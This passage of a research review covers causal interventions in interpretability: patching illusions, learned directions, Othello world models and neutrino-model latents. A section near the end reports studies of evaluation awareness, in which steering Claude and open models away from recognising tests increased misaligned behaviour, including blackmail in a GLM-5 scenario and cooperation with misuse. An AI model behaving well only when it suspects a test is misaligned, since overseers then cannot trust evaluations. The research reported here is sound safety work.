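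The researchers used three main tests for the illusion, and the direction in the feed-forward neurons failed all three. When they removed the disconnected part of the direction, most of the direction's effect disappeared. When they patched all the neurons, the right answer became slightly stronger. The disconnected part also distinguished the two name orders much better than the rest of the direction did. The researchers could find a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers, so the effect does not depend on anything the block has learned.

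The direction in the residual stream did much better. It had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the name-copying heads' attention is most sensitive, and it kept most of its effect after the disconnected part was removed. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend searching in the residual stream, through which all earlier layers' contributions at a token must pass.

"Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?" predicts that the illusion will be common in feed-forward blocks that lie between two components communicating through the residual stream. The block's neurons usually receive enough information to distinguish the inputs, and some combination of them can write the signal that the later component reads. In the larger GPT-2 XL, the paper reports directions that changed the completion of "The Eiffel Tower is in" from Paris to Rome. Again, the effect disappeared after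 removing the part of the direction disconnected from the block's output, or when patching the whole block. The illusion may explain why a method that changes a fact by editing one layer's weights works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. In many layers, the method's edits are nearly equivalent to an intervention along one direction.

### The dispute over the word "illusion"

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) apply the first test to the small network's third neuron, which carries the signal and should pass. Its direction is (0, 0, 1). The disconnected part is (0, −0.4, 0.8), because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0, and removing it leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). An interchange along this remainder raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of to 5, so the neuron keeps just 20% of its effect and fails the test. By the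 same calculation, the supposedly illusory direction keeps more of its effect, 40%.

These percentages depend on leaving the remainder at its length of 0.45. Rescaling it to length one removes the loss in this network and returns the output to 5, although Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the loss larger. Rescaling also removes the loss for the illusory direction, because the output depends on only one direction and both remainders point along it. With or without rescaling, the test cannot identify the illusion in this network. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the block's neurons affect 768 dimensions.

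Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels they give directions in their small network are arbitrary, because rotating the coordinates can turn the illusory direction into the one that carries the signal. But in a transformer, such a rotation would have to mix the activity of different components, which they regard as meaningful units. They also consider another interpretation of the GPT-2 result, in which the block contains two subspaces that both carry the names' order and normally cancel out, but they find this unlikely because it would have to be true of nearly every block between two communicating components. Wu and colleagues are more open to such explanations, and would regard well-supported cases as "interesting evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion".

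Wu and colleagues also doubt that the cases are well supported. The direction in the feed-forward neurons removed 46.7% of the model's preference but changed its answer only 4.2% of the time. For example, lowering the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25% would remove about half of the preference without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued in their original paper that several components often contribute to one signal, and that three with effects this large would change the answer. In the experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that this shows only that the model can be made to return the other prompt's answer, and that the direction may not work for any other fact.

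The two groups' measurements largely agree. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search for the names' order, interchanges succeeded 70% of the time in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% of the time in the feed-forward neurons. Wu and colleagues' criticisms weaken the evidence from facts and the test that removes the disconnected part, but they don't affect the comparison with the whole block, where one direction removed 46.7% of the preference and all the neurons together removed none.

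### Why a part can have a larger effect than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain when an intervention itself produces the effect, and they use whole-state patching as the reference for every learned direction. Whole-state patching copies the whole activation at a site and involves no learned choice, so its effect is the one the network itself passes through that site when the input changes.

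Let Δ = h(x′) − h(x) be the difference between the two activations, and let g be the gradient of the output score. As in attribution patching, the first-order effect of copying the whole activation is g·Δ, and the effect of an interchange along d is (d·g)(d·Δ). The decomposition takes two steps:

1. Choose perpendicular directions d₁, d₂ and so on that together span the activation space. The difference is then the sum of its parts, Δ = Σᵢ (dᵢ·Δ)dᵢ.
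2. Take the dot product of both sides with g, which gives g·Δ = Σᵢ (dᵢ·g)(dᵢ·Δ).

The left side is the effect of the whole, and each term on the right is the effect of one direction. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the effects of the others sum to a negative number.

In their two-dimensional example, the input changes only the first coordinate, so Δ = (1, 0), while the output depends equally on both, so g = (1, 1). The direction halfway between Δ and g has the largest effect:

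| Exchanged | Change in the activation | Change in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Direction of Δ, (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Halfway direction, (0.924, 0.383) | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| Perpendicular to it, (−0.383, 0.924) | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

The halfway direction gains 0.354 by raising the second coordinate, which the input never changes, and loses only 0.146 by moving less far along the first. The perpendicular direction has a negative effect because it moves the second coordinate back, not because the network has a second mechanism that opposes the first. The direction of Δ isolates the change exactly, but it has a smaller effect, 1.

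If the output depended only on the second coordinate, so that g = (0, 1), intervening on the whole activation would have no effect, but intervening on the halfway direction would still change the output by 0.5. Makelov and colleagues describe this case, with Δ as the disconnected direction and g as the dormant one.

When the effect of the whole is positive, the largest possible effect of a single direction, divided by the effect of the whole, is

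½(1 + 1/cos θ),

where θ is the angle between g and Δ. This is 1.207 at 45 degrees and 3.4 at 80 degrees. In the restaurant-review network from the first section, the angle is also 45 degrees if we measure how far the output falls. Patching the whole activation from an unfavourable review lowers the output from 5 to −5. An interchange along the direction halfway between (1.4, 0.2) and the output weights (4, −3), both first scaled to length one, lowers it to −7.07, although neither review gives an output below −5.

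Averaged over many pairs of inputs, the first-order effect of d is d·(Md), where M is the symmetric part of the average of the matrices gΔᵀ. Depending on d, this effect ranges from M's smallest eigenvalue to its largest. The average first-order effect of the whole of Δ is the sum of M's eigenvalues. These first-order results have been verified in the proof assistant Lean.

The training objective determines which direction in this range a method selects. Distributed alignment search usually minimises cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the desired answer becomes more probable, so it rewards a direction for exceeding the effect of the whole. An objective that rewards only the average effect would select the direction with the largest eigenvalue. A squared error penalises a direction whose effect is above or below the target. A difference of means does not use the effect of the intervention,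 so nothing in the method favours g.

### Measurements in fourteen language models

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks from six published sources. The tasks included grammar, sentiment, facts about cities and indirect object identification. They used fourteen models with between 124 million and 32 billion parameters, and in each model they trained directions with several objectives from the same random starting points.

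They began with the final state, the last layer's activation at the last token. The output depends on the input only through this state, so patching the whole state has the same effect as replacing the whole input, which they call the total effect. When the direction was trained with cross-entropy, patching it had more than the total effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, and the median for each model ranged from 1.64 to 3.00 times the total effect. Changing only the objective, to a squared error aimed at the total effect, brought the directions' effects to within a median of 3% of it.

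The angle between the average change in the activation and the average gradient had a median of 79.7 degrees. In tasks with two possible answers, this angle predicted the largest possible effect before any training, with a median error of 2.1–5.6%, depending on the model. These figures exclude Gemma-2-9B, which caps its final scores and fits the first-order theory less well.

A second feature that pushes the output in the opposite direction could also make the total effect look weak. For example, some grammar tasks compare "senators" with "minister", which changes both the noun and its number. When the researchers changed only the number, the effect of the learned directions still exceeded the total effect in all 84 combinations of model and task, by about as much as before. The excess also generally remained on new examples, although it often disappeared when the test sentences had a different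 construction.

A site is one part of the sentence at one layer, and it usually accounts for only part of the total effect. In the six smallest models, intervening on the learned direction had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 sites, typically by 14% of the total effect.

The next table shows results for a film review in Qwen2.5-0.5B, as multiples of the total effect. Each whole-state figure is the site's effect either alone or in combination with one other part of the sentence, whichever is larger. For the last column, the researchers froze attention by making all later attention heads keep their attention weights from the run without an intervention.

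| Site | Whole activation | Learned direction | Learned direction, attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| "I", layer 16 | About 0 | 0.048 | 0.006 |
| Final state | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

At "cherished", the direction works mostly by changing how much later layers attend to particular words. Across all sites, freezing attention removed 58% of the learned directions' excess but only 10% of the effect of whole-state patching. Freezing attention makes no difference at the final state, because no attention follows it.

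At 4,300 sites, the learned direction changed the output even though whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, alone or in combination. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the total effect, but a tenth were above 43%. A researcher using a map of learned effects could therefore conclude that the network uses a site when there is little evidence that it does.

Changing the objective also changed the effects inside the network. Directions trained with a squared error toward the total effect still had larger effects than whole-state patching, because a single site usually carries only part of the total effect. Directions trained toward the effect of whole-state patching at the same site came close to matching it. The objective therefore largely determines the size of the learned effect, but a direction trained to match the whole-state patching effect cannot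 independently confirm it.

Untrained directions provide more convincing evidence. Outside the name task, intervening along differences of means had 0.88 times the summed effect of whole-state patching, and intervening along average gradients had 0.93 times. The direction halfway between the two had 2.11 times the effect. The excess over whole-state patching therefore comes from the choice of direction, and training is only one way to find such a direction.

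### CausalGym and a check for published results

CausalGym is a benchmark of 29 grammar tasks. It ranks methods for finding concepts in a model by how much their interventions change the model's output. Distributed alignment search comes first, with a median score two to three times that of whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the benchmark's code had swapped the token positions of the base and source inputs, which affected 19 tasks. On the ten unaffected tasks, distributed alignment search beat whole-state patching in all 90 published comparisons, while the other methods did so in 76 of 600. After Tanyel and Ayvaz corrected the code, distributed alignment search still beat whole-state patching on all 19 affected tasks at each of the five model sizes they reran.

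They then compared distributed alignment search with whole-state patching at the sites where the learned directions scored best. Distributed alignment search outscored whole-state patching there by 1.02 to 1.08 times its lead in the ranking, so the lead does not come from finding better sites. CausalGym also reports how much each method's score exceeds its score on a control task with arbitrary labels. By this measure, distributed alignment search beat whole-state patching on the median task only in the two smallest of nine models. Not every conclusion from the benchmark needs revising, since one published account of how information moves through a model during a grammar task also agreed with the whole-state patching results.

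Tigges and colleagues reported a score of 109.8% for a sentiment direction at a site where patching the whole state scores exactly 100%. A rerun gave 114.7%, but with an uncertainty range of 85.0% to 137.4%, so the direction may not score higher than the whole state.

A benchmark that counts correct answers can hide that a learned direction has a larger effect than whole-state patching, because the two score the same once both get every answer right. Sometimes a learned direction should score higher, as on RAVEL, where a successful intervention must change only one attribute and patching the whole state can change others.

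For studies that report the size of an effect, Tanyel and Ayvaz propose three steps:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same site, alone and together with one other part of the sentence, and keep the larger result.
2. Divide the learned effect by this reference. If the ratio is reliably above one, attribute the excess to the choice of direction and do not count it as stronger evidence about the site.
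3. If the reference is not reliably above zero, do not take the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site.

They also recommend freezing attention in every case to see whether the learned effect depends on it. The procedure takes at most five patched runs per pair of inputs, which is little compute compared with training a direction.

The check compares sizes, so it cannot establish whether a direction represents a concept. In the three-neuron network, the illusory direction has exactly the same effect as the whole activation, so it would pass. The residual-stream direction in GPT-2 would show an excess (140.7% against 123.6%), even though other tests support it. The reference would also miss the contribution of a site that matters only in combination with two or more others. The measurements inside the network cover single directions and mostly small models, and none of the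 models had been trained to follow instructions.

### Activations that the network never produces

Intervening on the halfway direction has a larger effect than intervening on the whole activation because it moves the activation to places where the inputs never move it. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) investigate how often interventions produce unnatural activations and when this matters.

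Combining parts of natural activations can easily produce an unnatural one. Suppose all natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that if natural activations fill a convex region, some exchange of coordinates leads outside it unless the region is a box aligned with the axes. When the concepts that the coordinates represent tend to occur together, the activations do not fill such a box.

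In language models, three kinds of intervention moved activations further from natural ones than expected from comparing natural activations with each other. The interventions were adding a difference of means, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and applying a variant of distributed alignment search that also learns how many dimensions to exchange. This shows that the altered activations were unusual, but not that the conclusions drawn from them were wrong.

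Some departures from natural activations are harmless. If the next weight matrix W maps a change v in the activation h to zero, then W(h + v) = Wh, and v cannot affect anything later in the network. A change can also be harmless if the network's behaviour depends only on whether a quantity is positive or negative. An interchange may then create a combination of values that never occurs naturally, yet leave every sign, and therefore the behaviour, unchanged. Whether a departure is harmless also depends on the claim being tested, because a change that leaves the final output intact may still alter the layers in between and mislead someone who wants to explain them.

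The harmful cases involve hidden pathways, parts of the network that are inactive on natural inputs but become active after an intervention. Grant and colleagues construct an example with four input coordinates and three neurons, each of which outputs zero if its total is negative:

- Neuron 1 computes 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5.
- Neuron 2 computes h₂ − 0.5.
- Neuron 3 computes h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄.

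The network assigns an input to class A if the sum of the three outputs is positive. The natural activations for class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), which activate neurons 1 and 2 respectively. For class B they are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which activate none.

The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first class B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The network now assigns the input to class A, as intended, but only because neuron 3 outputs 0.5. That neuron is inactive for every natural input of either class. A difference of means can therefore activate a hidden pathway too, even though it isn't trained to produce a larger effect.

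A hidden pathway may also have no visible effect until the context changes. In an extended version of the example, the same edited activation leads to class A when a context value is below 0.75, but to a third class, C, when that value is between 0.75 and 1. Without the edit, no context value below 1 leads to class C. An experimenter who tested only values below 0.75 would wrongly conclude that the intervention had no side effects.

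Grant and colleagues try to keep interventions closer to natural activations by adding a penalty to the training of distributed alignment search. When an interchange should produce an activation with certain concept values, they average natural activations that have those values and penalise the intervened activation's distance from this average. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, a small penalty brought intervened activations closer to natural ones without making the interventions less accurate.

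Grant and colleagues obtained a clearer improvement on artificial data with ten classes. Training only on this distance, instead of on behaviour, reduced the departure from 0.032 to 0.007 along the dimensions that mattered, while accuracy stayed above 99%. The resulting directions also worked better on classes that were absent from training. The method requires knowing which natural activations have the right concept values, and it penalises harmless departures as well as harmful ones. Grant and colleagues say they have no reliable way to tell the two apart.

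The examples of harm all come from small constructed networks. The 4,300 sites where whole-state patching had no significant positive effect suggest that something similar happens in trained language models. Limiting the size of the change would not prevent this harm, because an interchange along one direction never moves an activation further than copying the whole activation does.

### Controlling an output and explaining it

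The interventions in all these experiments do change the output. If a direction makes GPT-2 favour the wrong name or reverses a film review's predicted sentiment, the network can respond to that direction, and someone who wants to control the output may be able to use it. But a direction with a larger effect does not necessarily isolate a concept more cleanly, as the two-dimensional example shows.

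Tanyel and Ayvaz warn that an edit trained to remove a harmful behaviour may suppress it through a route the network does not normally use, leaving the original route in place. They tested only interchange interventions, so how often this happens with steering or ablation is still unknown.

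## Case studies in trained models

Some studies have found internal activity in a trained network that correlates with a concept, then intervened on that activity. How much each study established depends largely on how easily it could have passed its test by accident.

### A network that tracks an Othello board

In Othello, two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and turn over any line of the opponent's discs that they enclose between two of their own. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only the names of the squares played, such as C5, and learned to predict the next move. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. Memorisation cannot explain this, because a network trained without the quarter of possible games that open with C5 still had an error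 rate of only 0.02%.

In Othello, the legal moves depend on the discs on the board, so Li and colleagues tested whether the network's activations encode the board state. Linear probes for the colour of a disc did poorly, but probes with a hidden layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a probe this flexible might have computed the board state itself instead of reading it from the activations. The same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of the time on an untrained network, which makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

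Li and colleagues ran a stronger test by intervening on the network's activations. They chose one square and adjusted the activation by gradient descent until the probe's output for that square changed to a different disc. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting as errors both illegal moves it included and legal moves it left out. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position with the edit and 2.68 without it. On boards that no legal game can reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59.

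*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explains why the linear probes had failed. If a direction encodes whether a disc belongs to the current player or the opponent, it points toward black on black's turns and toward white on white's turns, so a linear probe for colour cannot use it. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" avoid this problem.

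These probes also provided directions for steering. Adding a multiple of the right direction at every layer worked at least as well as gradient descent:

| Edit | Errors without an edit | Gradient descent | Adding a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

These comparisons use predictions made without an edit as the baseline and don't include a random push of equal length as a control. This omission matters less than it would for a change in tone or sentiment, because the rules of Othello determine exactly which moves are legal. A random push could easily damage the predictions, but it would be very unlikely to produce the legal moves for a board with one particular square changed.

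Repeating the edit on every square shows which squares a predicted move depends on. In the network trained on random games, these were almost always the squares that made the move legal. In a network trained on championship games, many other squares also mattered, as one would expect if it had learned some strategy. These maps come close to the field's goal of listing the causal links between named concepts and an output.

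Both studies edited several layers. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the layer after the first edit restored the original disc, and the network stopped restoring it only after repeated edits. Later layers can restore the disc because they also receive information from earlier moves, which the edit leaves unchanged. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) concludes that reading a world model may take only one layer, but controlling it may require edits at several. *MetaOthello* (2026) repeated the edit at all eight layers and warns that this may be too strong an intervention.

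The network can probably predict some moves without first computing the whole board. From about move 30, Nanda and colleagues often found that the correct moves appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. Editing the board representation still worked late in the game, with 0.11 errors on average, so they suggest that the network has several circuits and that simpler ones may be enough when few squares remain empty. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) nevertheless describes the network as updating the board and then using it to predict moves. The interventions show that the network uses its board representation, but they do not establish that every prediction depends on it.

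In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven other language models on Othello and found that they learned similar board features. This makes it less likely that the original result was specific to one network, but the evidence comes from probing, so it does not extend the causal claim to these models.

### Readable latents that one output ignores

The Othello researchers knew in advance that the output should depend on the board, but researchers studying a scientific model may not know which of the readable concepts an output depends on. IceCube, a neutrino telescope in Antarctica, records light from particle events in the ice. A transformer called PolarBERT turns each event into an activation of 256 numbers, and a small network called the direction head uses only this activation to estimate where the neutrino came from.

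Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 1,024 latents on these activations. A latent here is one entry in the autoencoder's list of strengths, together with its direction. Replacing an activation with its reconstruction moved the estimated direction by 0.65° on average, while replacing it with the average activation moved the estimate by 56°. The autoencoder therefore preserves nearly everything the direction head uses.

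A latent counted as validated only if it distinguished two kinds of event in new data, and still did so among events matched for amount of light, number of pulses and true direction. Only three latents in the final layer passed. Two respond to clean events, and one to events dominated by pulses that the detector did not fully digitise, which are more likely to be noise. The strongest latent was more active for a bright, clean event than for a dim, noisy one in 91% of pairs, and in 79% after matching.

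The direction head hardly uses any of them. Removing the bright-clean latent increased the error by 0.034°, and removing unrelated latents that are active equally often increased it by 0.024°. Giving noisy events the latent values of clean ones, or the reverse, had no effect either. Because the head has no other input, backups elsewhere in the network cannot explain these results. Backups within the activation could, so the researchers also removed large families of latents whose activity rises or falls with the share of noisy pulses:

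| Removed | Change in direction error | Change in predicted log error (second head) |
|---|---|---|
| Bright-clean latent | +0.03° | +0.31 |
| Both clean latents | +0.03° | +0.32 |
| 194 latents associated with clean events | −0.02° | +0.78 |
| Noise latent | 0.00° | −0.059 |
| 135 latents associated with noisy events | −0.01° | −0.085 |

A fourth latent did affect the direction estimates. Its average activity rises with brightness, but it failed validation because it does not cleanly separate bright events from dim ones. Setting it to zero raised the error by 15.0° for bright, clean events and by 10.9° for dim, clean ones. Raising it above its natural value also made the estimates worse. If the head used this latent as a measure of brightness, raising and lowering it should have had different effects. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues conclude that the latent helps keep the activation well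 formed. The added error may therefore come from creating unnatural activations. The experiment thus shows that the head depends on the latent, but not what the latent represents.

The head's gradients also gave incomplete information, since a direction can dominate the average sensitivity without being important for a typical event. One direction accounted for 98% of the head's total sensitivity across all events but none of its sensitivity for the median event. Its cosine with any validated latent was at most 0.15.

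The last column of the table comes from a second head, which the researchers trained on the same activations to predict the size of the direction error. Its output is log(1 + error in degrees), so an increase of 0.31 multiplies 1 + error by 1.36 and turns a predicted error of 10° into 14°. In all four autoencoders that the researchers trained, removing the bright-clean latent had a much larger effect than removing matched controls. The noise latent had an effect above their threshold in only one of the three autoencoders that contained it.

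The same latents affected one output and not the other, so calling a latent causal requires specifying the output. It also requires specifying the layer, because PolarBERT's earlier layers could use an event's cleanliness to compute its direction even if the head does not. In an exception to the family results, removing the clean family in one autoencoder changed the predicted direction by about 10°, because the family included a latent that was important for reconstructing activations in general.

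The second head is useful for choosing events. Keeping the 20% of events with the smallest predicted errors reduced the median direction error from 51.3° to 3.15°, while keeping the brightest 20% reduced it only to 20.2°. A linear regression on the full activation did as well as the head. Neither predictor needs the autoencoder, which helps explain the selection but did not improve it.

### Edits that must lead to the right trajectory

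An edit can also change a prediction briefly without changing what the model computes afterwards. For a harder test, Liu and Chen trained recurrent networks to predict the motion of two objects that can collide in a simulated arena. Each network has a state of 192 numbers, which it updates at every time step, so one edit can influence all later predictions. The network had to predict what would have happened if one object had been moving at a different velocity.

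Their method works as follows:

1. Run the network on the original observations and again with one component of one object's velocity changed. Record the difference between the two states, and repeat this for 1,024 cases.
2. Find the four directions that best account for these differences.
3. Fit a linear formula that calculates the dose for each direction from the objects' positions and velocities and the requested change.
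4. In a new case, add the four directions once, at these doses, and let the network run for 12 steps without further observations.
5. Compare the predicted trajectory with what the simulator produces for the changed velocity.

The formula never uses the state the network would have reached with the changed velocity, so the edit does not simply copy the answer.

Four directions was the smallest number tested that passed in at least two of three development networks, after one and two had failed to do so. Liu and Chen then fixed the procedure and applied it to three newly trained networks, fitting new directions for each. Two passed both with and without collisions. The third passed only with collisions, because only 71% of its edits met all the criteria without them. Random pushes of equal length passed in none of the three networks. The controls with no edit, the wrong object or the wrong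 time also met the requirements set in advance.

The procedure generalised to some new requests. Directions fitted at step 7 also worked at steps 5, 6, 8 and 9. The directions and the formula came only from changes to one velocity component, but they could also change both components of an object's velocity at once. In networks never trained on such double changes, a median of 90% of them succeeded.

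Edits meant to change an object's position passed the basic trajectory test in all three development networks, but so did random edits and no edit at all. Edits to the wrong object were not clearly worse either. Without these controls, the researchers could have reported finding directions for position.

The velocity result is good evidence that four directions are enough to start the right trajectory, but it does not yield a causal model with four variables. Only about 2–3% of the directions' estimated effect on the next state stays within the space they span. The rest spreads through the other 188 dimensions, so explaining the trajectory requires tracking the whole state.

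### Mapping effects between latents

In *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays* (2022), Leeb, Bauer and colleagues measured how individual latents affect one another, whereas Liu and Chen treated their directions as a group. They studied variational autoencoders, in which an encoder f compresses an image into a short list of latent variables z and a decoder g turns the list back into an image. Training adds noise to the latents, so the decoder learns to ignore small changes in them.

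The researchers replaced one latent with a random value, decoded the result into an image and encoded that image again. Let r(z) = f(g(z)) be the outcome of this round trip, and let z′ be z with latent j replaced. The effect of latent j on latent k is Mⱼₖ, where

Mⱼₖ² = ½ × average of (rₖ(z′) − rₖ(z))².

The latents are approximately standard normal, so the mean squared difference between two independent values is about 2. The factor of ½ therefore makes Mⱼⱼ about 1 if the encoder fully recovers the new value. If the decoder ignores the latent, Mⱼⱼ is 0.

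Replacing one latent reveals its effects on all the others, so a model with 24 latents needs 24 sets of interventions to measure all 576 entries of M. Leeb and colleagues did this for a model trained on computer-generated pictures of simple objects in a room. Three pairs of latents illustrate the results:

| Latents | Effect of the first on the second | Effect of the second on the first |
|---|---|---|
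| 20 and 4 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| 4 and 21 | 0.52 | 0.06 |
| 16 and 22 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

Leeb and colleagues interpret the relationship between latents 20 and 4 as an arrow from 20 to 4. Latents 16 and 22, which both control the floor's colour, affect each other almost equally. Leeb and colleagues suggest treating such pairs as a single variable, since a model may need two dimensions to represent something cyclic.

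The interventions also showed that one correlation was misleading. A standard score based on how well each latent predicts the object's size gave latent 4 a share of 0.13 and latent 20 a share of 0.86. When the researchers allowed only changes that corresponded to a different size, intervening on latent 4 had an effect of 0.02, compared with 0.99 for latent 20. Latent 4 predicts size because latent 20 influences latent 4, but latent 4 does not control size itself.

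The arrow between latents 20 and 4 appears only after the encoder has processed the new image, because the decoder receives both latents together and never computes one from the other. If the replacement creates a combination of latents that no training image would produce, decoding and re-encoding tends to return a more familiar combination, which changes other latents. The map therefore describes how the encoder and decoder behave together, not the causal steps within one forward pass. It also covers only individual latents, so it misses structure along directions that combine several of them.

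### Randomising the world instead of the network

A sparse autoencoder can help find causes without any intervention on a network. *Exploratory Causal Inference in SAEnce* (Mencattini, Cadei and Locatello, 2025) uses one to analyse an experiment in which biologists randomly exposed ants to a treatment or a control substance and filmed them. Researchers would normally decide which behaviours to look for before labelling the videos. Mencattini and colleagues instead processed the videos with a pretrained image model, trained a sparse autoencoder on its activations, and looked for latents whose activity differed between treated and untreated ants.

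The main difficulty is that a real effect on one behaviour can slightly change many latents. Suppose one latent measures grooming exactly, while thousands of others each include 1% of the same signal. In a small trial only the first will differ significantly between the groups, but in a large enough trial they all will. Correcting for the number of tests does not solve this, because the small differences are real. Mencattini and colleagues therefore select the latent with the largest effect, test whether the remaining latents still differ between the groups among cases with similar values of the selected one, and repeat until no significant difference remains. In simulated trials with photographs of faces, standard tests flagged more and more irrelevant latents as the samples grew, while this procedure largely avoided the problem.

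Using 44 ant videos, the procedure selected two of 4,608 latents. One predicted grooming better than any other latent, but it was still a mediocre detector, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.40. Earlier analyses of hand-labelled videos had also found an effect on grooming. The other latent detected a black mark in the background that, by chance, appeared only in videos from one treatment group. Because the sample was so small, the researchers had not applied the usual correction for multiple tests, and leaving it out makes false discoveries more likely.

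Randomising the treatment supports the causal claim that it changed the ants' behaviour. The latents were used only to measure that behaviour, so the experiment provides no evidence that the image model uses the grooming direction. The background mark also shows that an expert has to check what each latent measures, even when the treatment is random.

### Directions linked to awareness of being tested

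Developers have begun to use similar interventions to assess language models before release. A model that recognises a safety test may behave better during the test than in ordinary use. Anthropic used interpretability methods to investigate this possibility in the assessment accompanying its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*.

*Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that Anthropic found Claude Sonnet 4.5 became more aware of evaluations during the later stages of training. Sparse autoencoder latents related to evaluations, including one labelled "AI safety", also became more active. The researchers steered along these latents and along directions from contrasting texts, such as statements that a scenario was fictional or real. Claude then mentioned less often that it might be in a test and sometimes gave more misaligned responses. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* reports that subtracting one evaluation-awareness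 vector raised a misalignment score from 0% to 8%.

Anthropic continued this work with Claude Mythos Preview, described in its *System Card* (April 2026). AISTR's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that the company also searched the model's activations for awareness that the model did not express in words. Suppressing the associated directions increased misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with human misuse.

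These interventions give developers a reason not to take a perfect test score at face value, but they are weaker evidence that awareness of the test caused the good behaviour. Steering might change the behaviour by reducing awareness, or it might change it directly. For example, suppressing the "AI safety" latent could make a model less cautious whether or not the model recognised a test. If the model then voices less suspicion and misbehaves more, that result is consistent with both explanations.

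Comparing a direction's effects with those of an unrelated direction should help to show which effects are specific to it, but choosing the unrelated direction is difficult. In a replication on the open-weight model GLM-5, reported by gentic.news, the model was placed in a scenario where it could resort to blackmail. A vector about placing objects on shelves, used as a control, could change the blackmail rate as much as a vector about evaluations. A single unrelated vector is therefore a poor neutral baseline.

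The effect also depends on the model. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports mixed results from steering open-weight models. Steering Qwen3 toward unawareness of being tested doubled the rate at which it carried out harmful tasks.

Researchers cannot know how a released model would have behaved if it had not recognised a test. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* avoids this problem by training a model to behave differently in evaluation and deployment in a known way. The training documents described the model as writing type hints, optional labels in Python code, during evaluations but not in deployment. Adding a steering vector during an evaluation made the model act as if it were deployed. Type hints have nothing to do with caution, so a general loss of caution cannot explain the result.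 This is the clearest evidence that steering can counteract evaluation awareness, but the researchers had deliberately trained this model's awareness, and a released model may represent its awareness differently.

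## What must be shown before a finding is called causal

Researchers often describe their findings in stronger causal terms than their experiments support. Joshi and colleagues measured how often this happens in a pilot study of 50 papers on the internals of AI models, published between 2021 and 2026. They extracted 186 claims and placed each on Pearl's ladder twice, once according to what the method can establish and once according to how the claim is worded.

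| Rung | Typical methods | Typical wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Association | Probing, recording which latents are active | "correlates with", "predicts", "is decodable from" |
| 2. Intervention | Ablation, patching, steering | "causally affects", "mediates", "is sufficient for" |
| 3. Counterfactual | Tests of necessity or uniqueness | "encodes", "computes", "the circuit" |

The wording matched the method in 86 of the 185 claims with valid grades, was one rung too high in 76, and was two rungs too high in 23. It therefore exceeded the method in 53.5% of claims (95% confidence interval about 44–63%). A typical one-rung gap was calling a patching result "the circuit" for a task, and a typical two-rung gap was using "encodes" to describe a probing result. Gaps were about as common in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere (52.9%), so lack of space does not explain them. The average rate of gaps was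 64% in papers on circuits and 35% in applied papers.

Claude Opus 4.5 produced the main annotations under human oversight. Seven models, including Opus 4.5 again, then graded the same claims using the same codebook. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.66 for methods and 0.56 for wording. The wording score was below the 0.6 threshold that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34% to 66% depending on the model, and Opus 4.5 found a gap in only 42% of claims when it worked from the fixed prompt. A check of 43 claims against the original papers found that 84% needed no correction.

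The result also depends on how one reads ordinary words. "Encodes" often means only that a probe can read something, and "the circuit" may mean only the circuit that the researchers found. Counting 12 such claims as having no gap lowers the rate to 47%. The paper's checklist for researchers lists "X encodes Y" under association, but the codebook puts "encodes" on the third rung and grades "may encode" the same way. The survey is therefore good evidence of loose wording but not of false findings, as Joshi and colleagues emphasise. One of the papers they used to calibrate the grading had wording one or two rungs above its methods, yet several groups had replicated its results.

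### What a causal claim needs to specify

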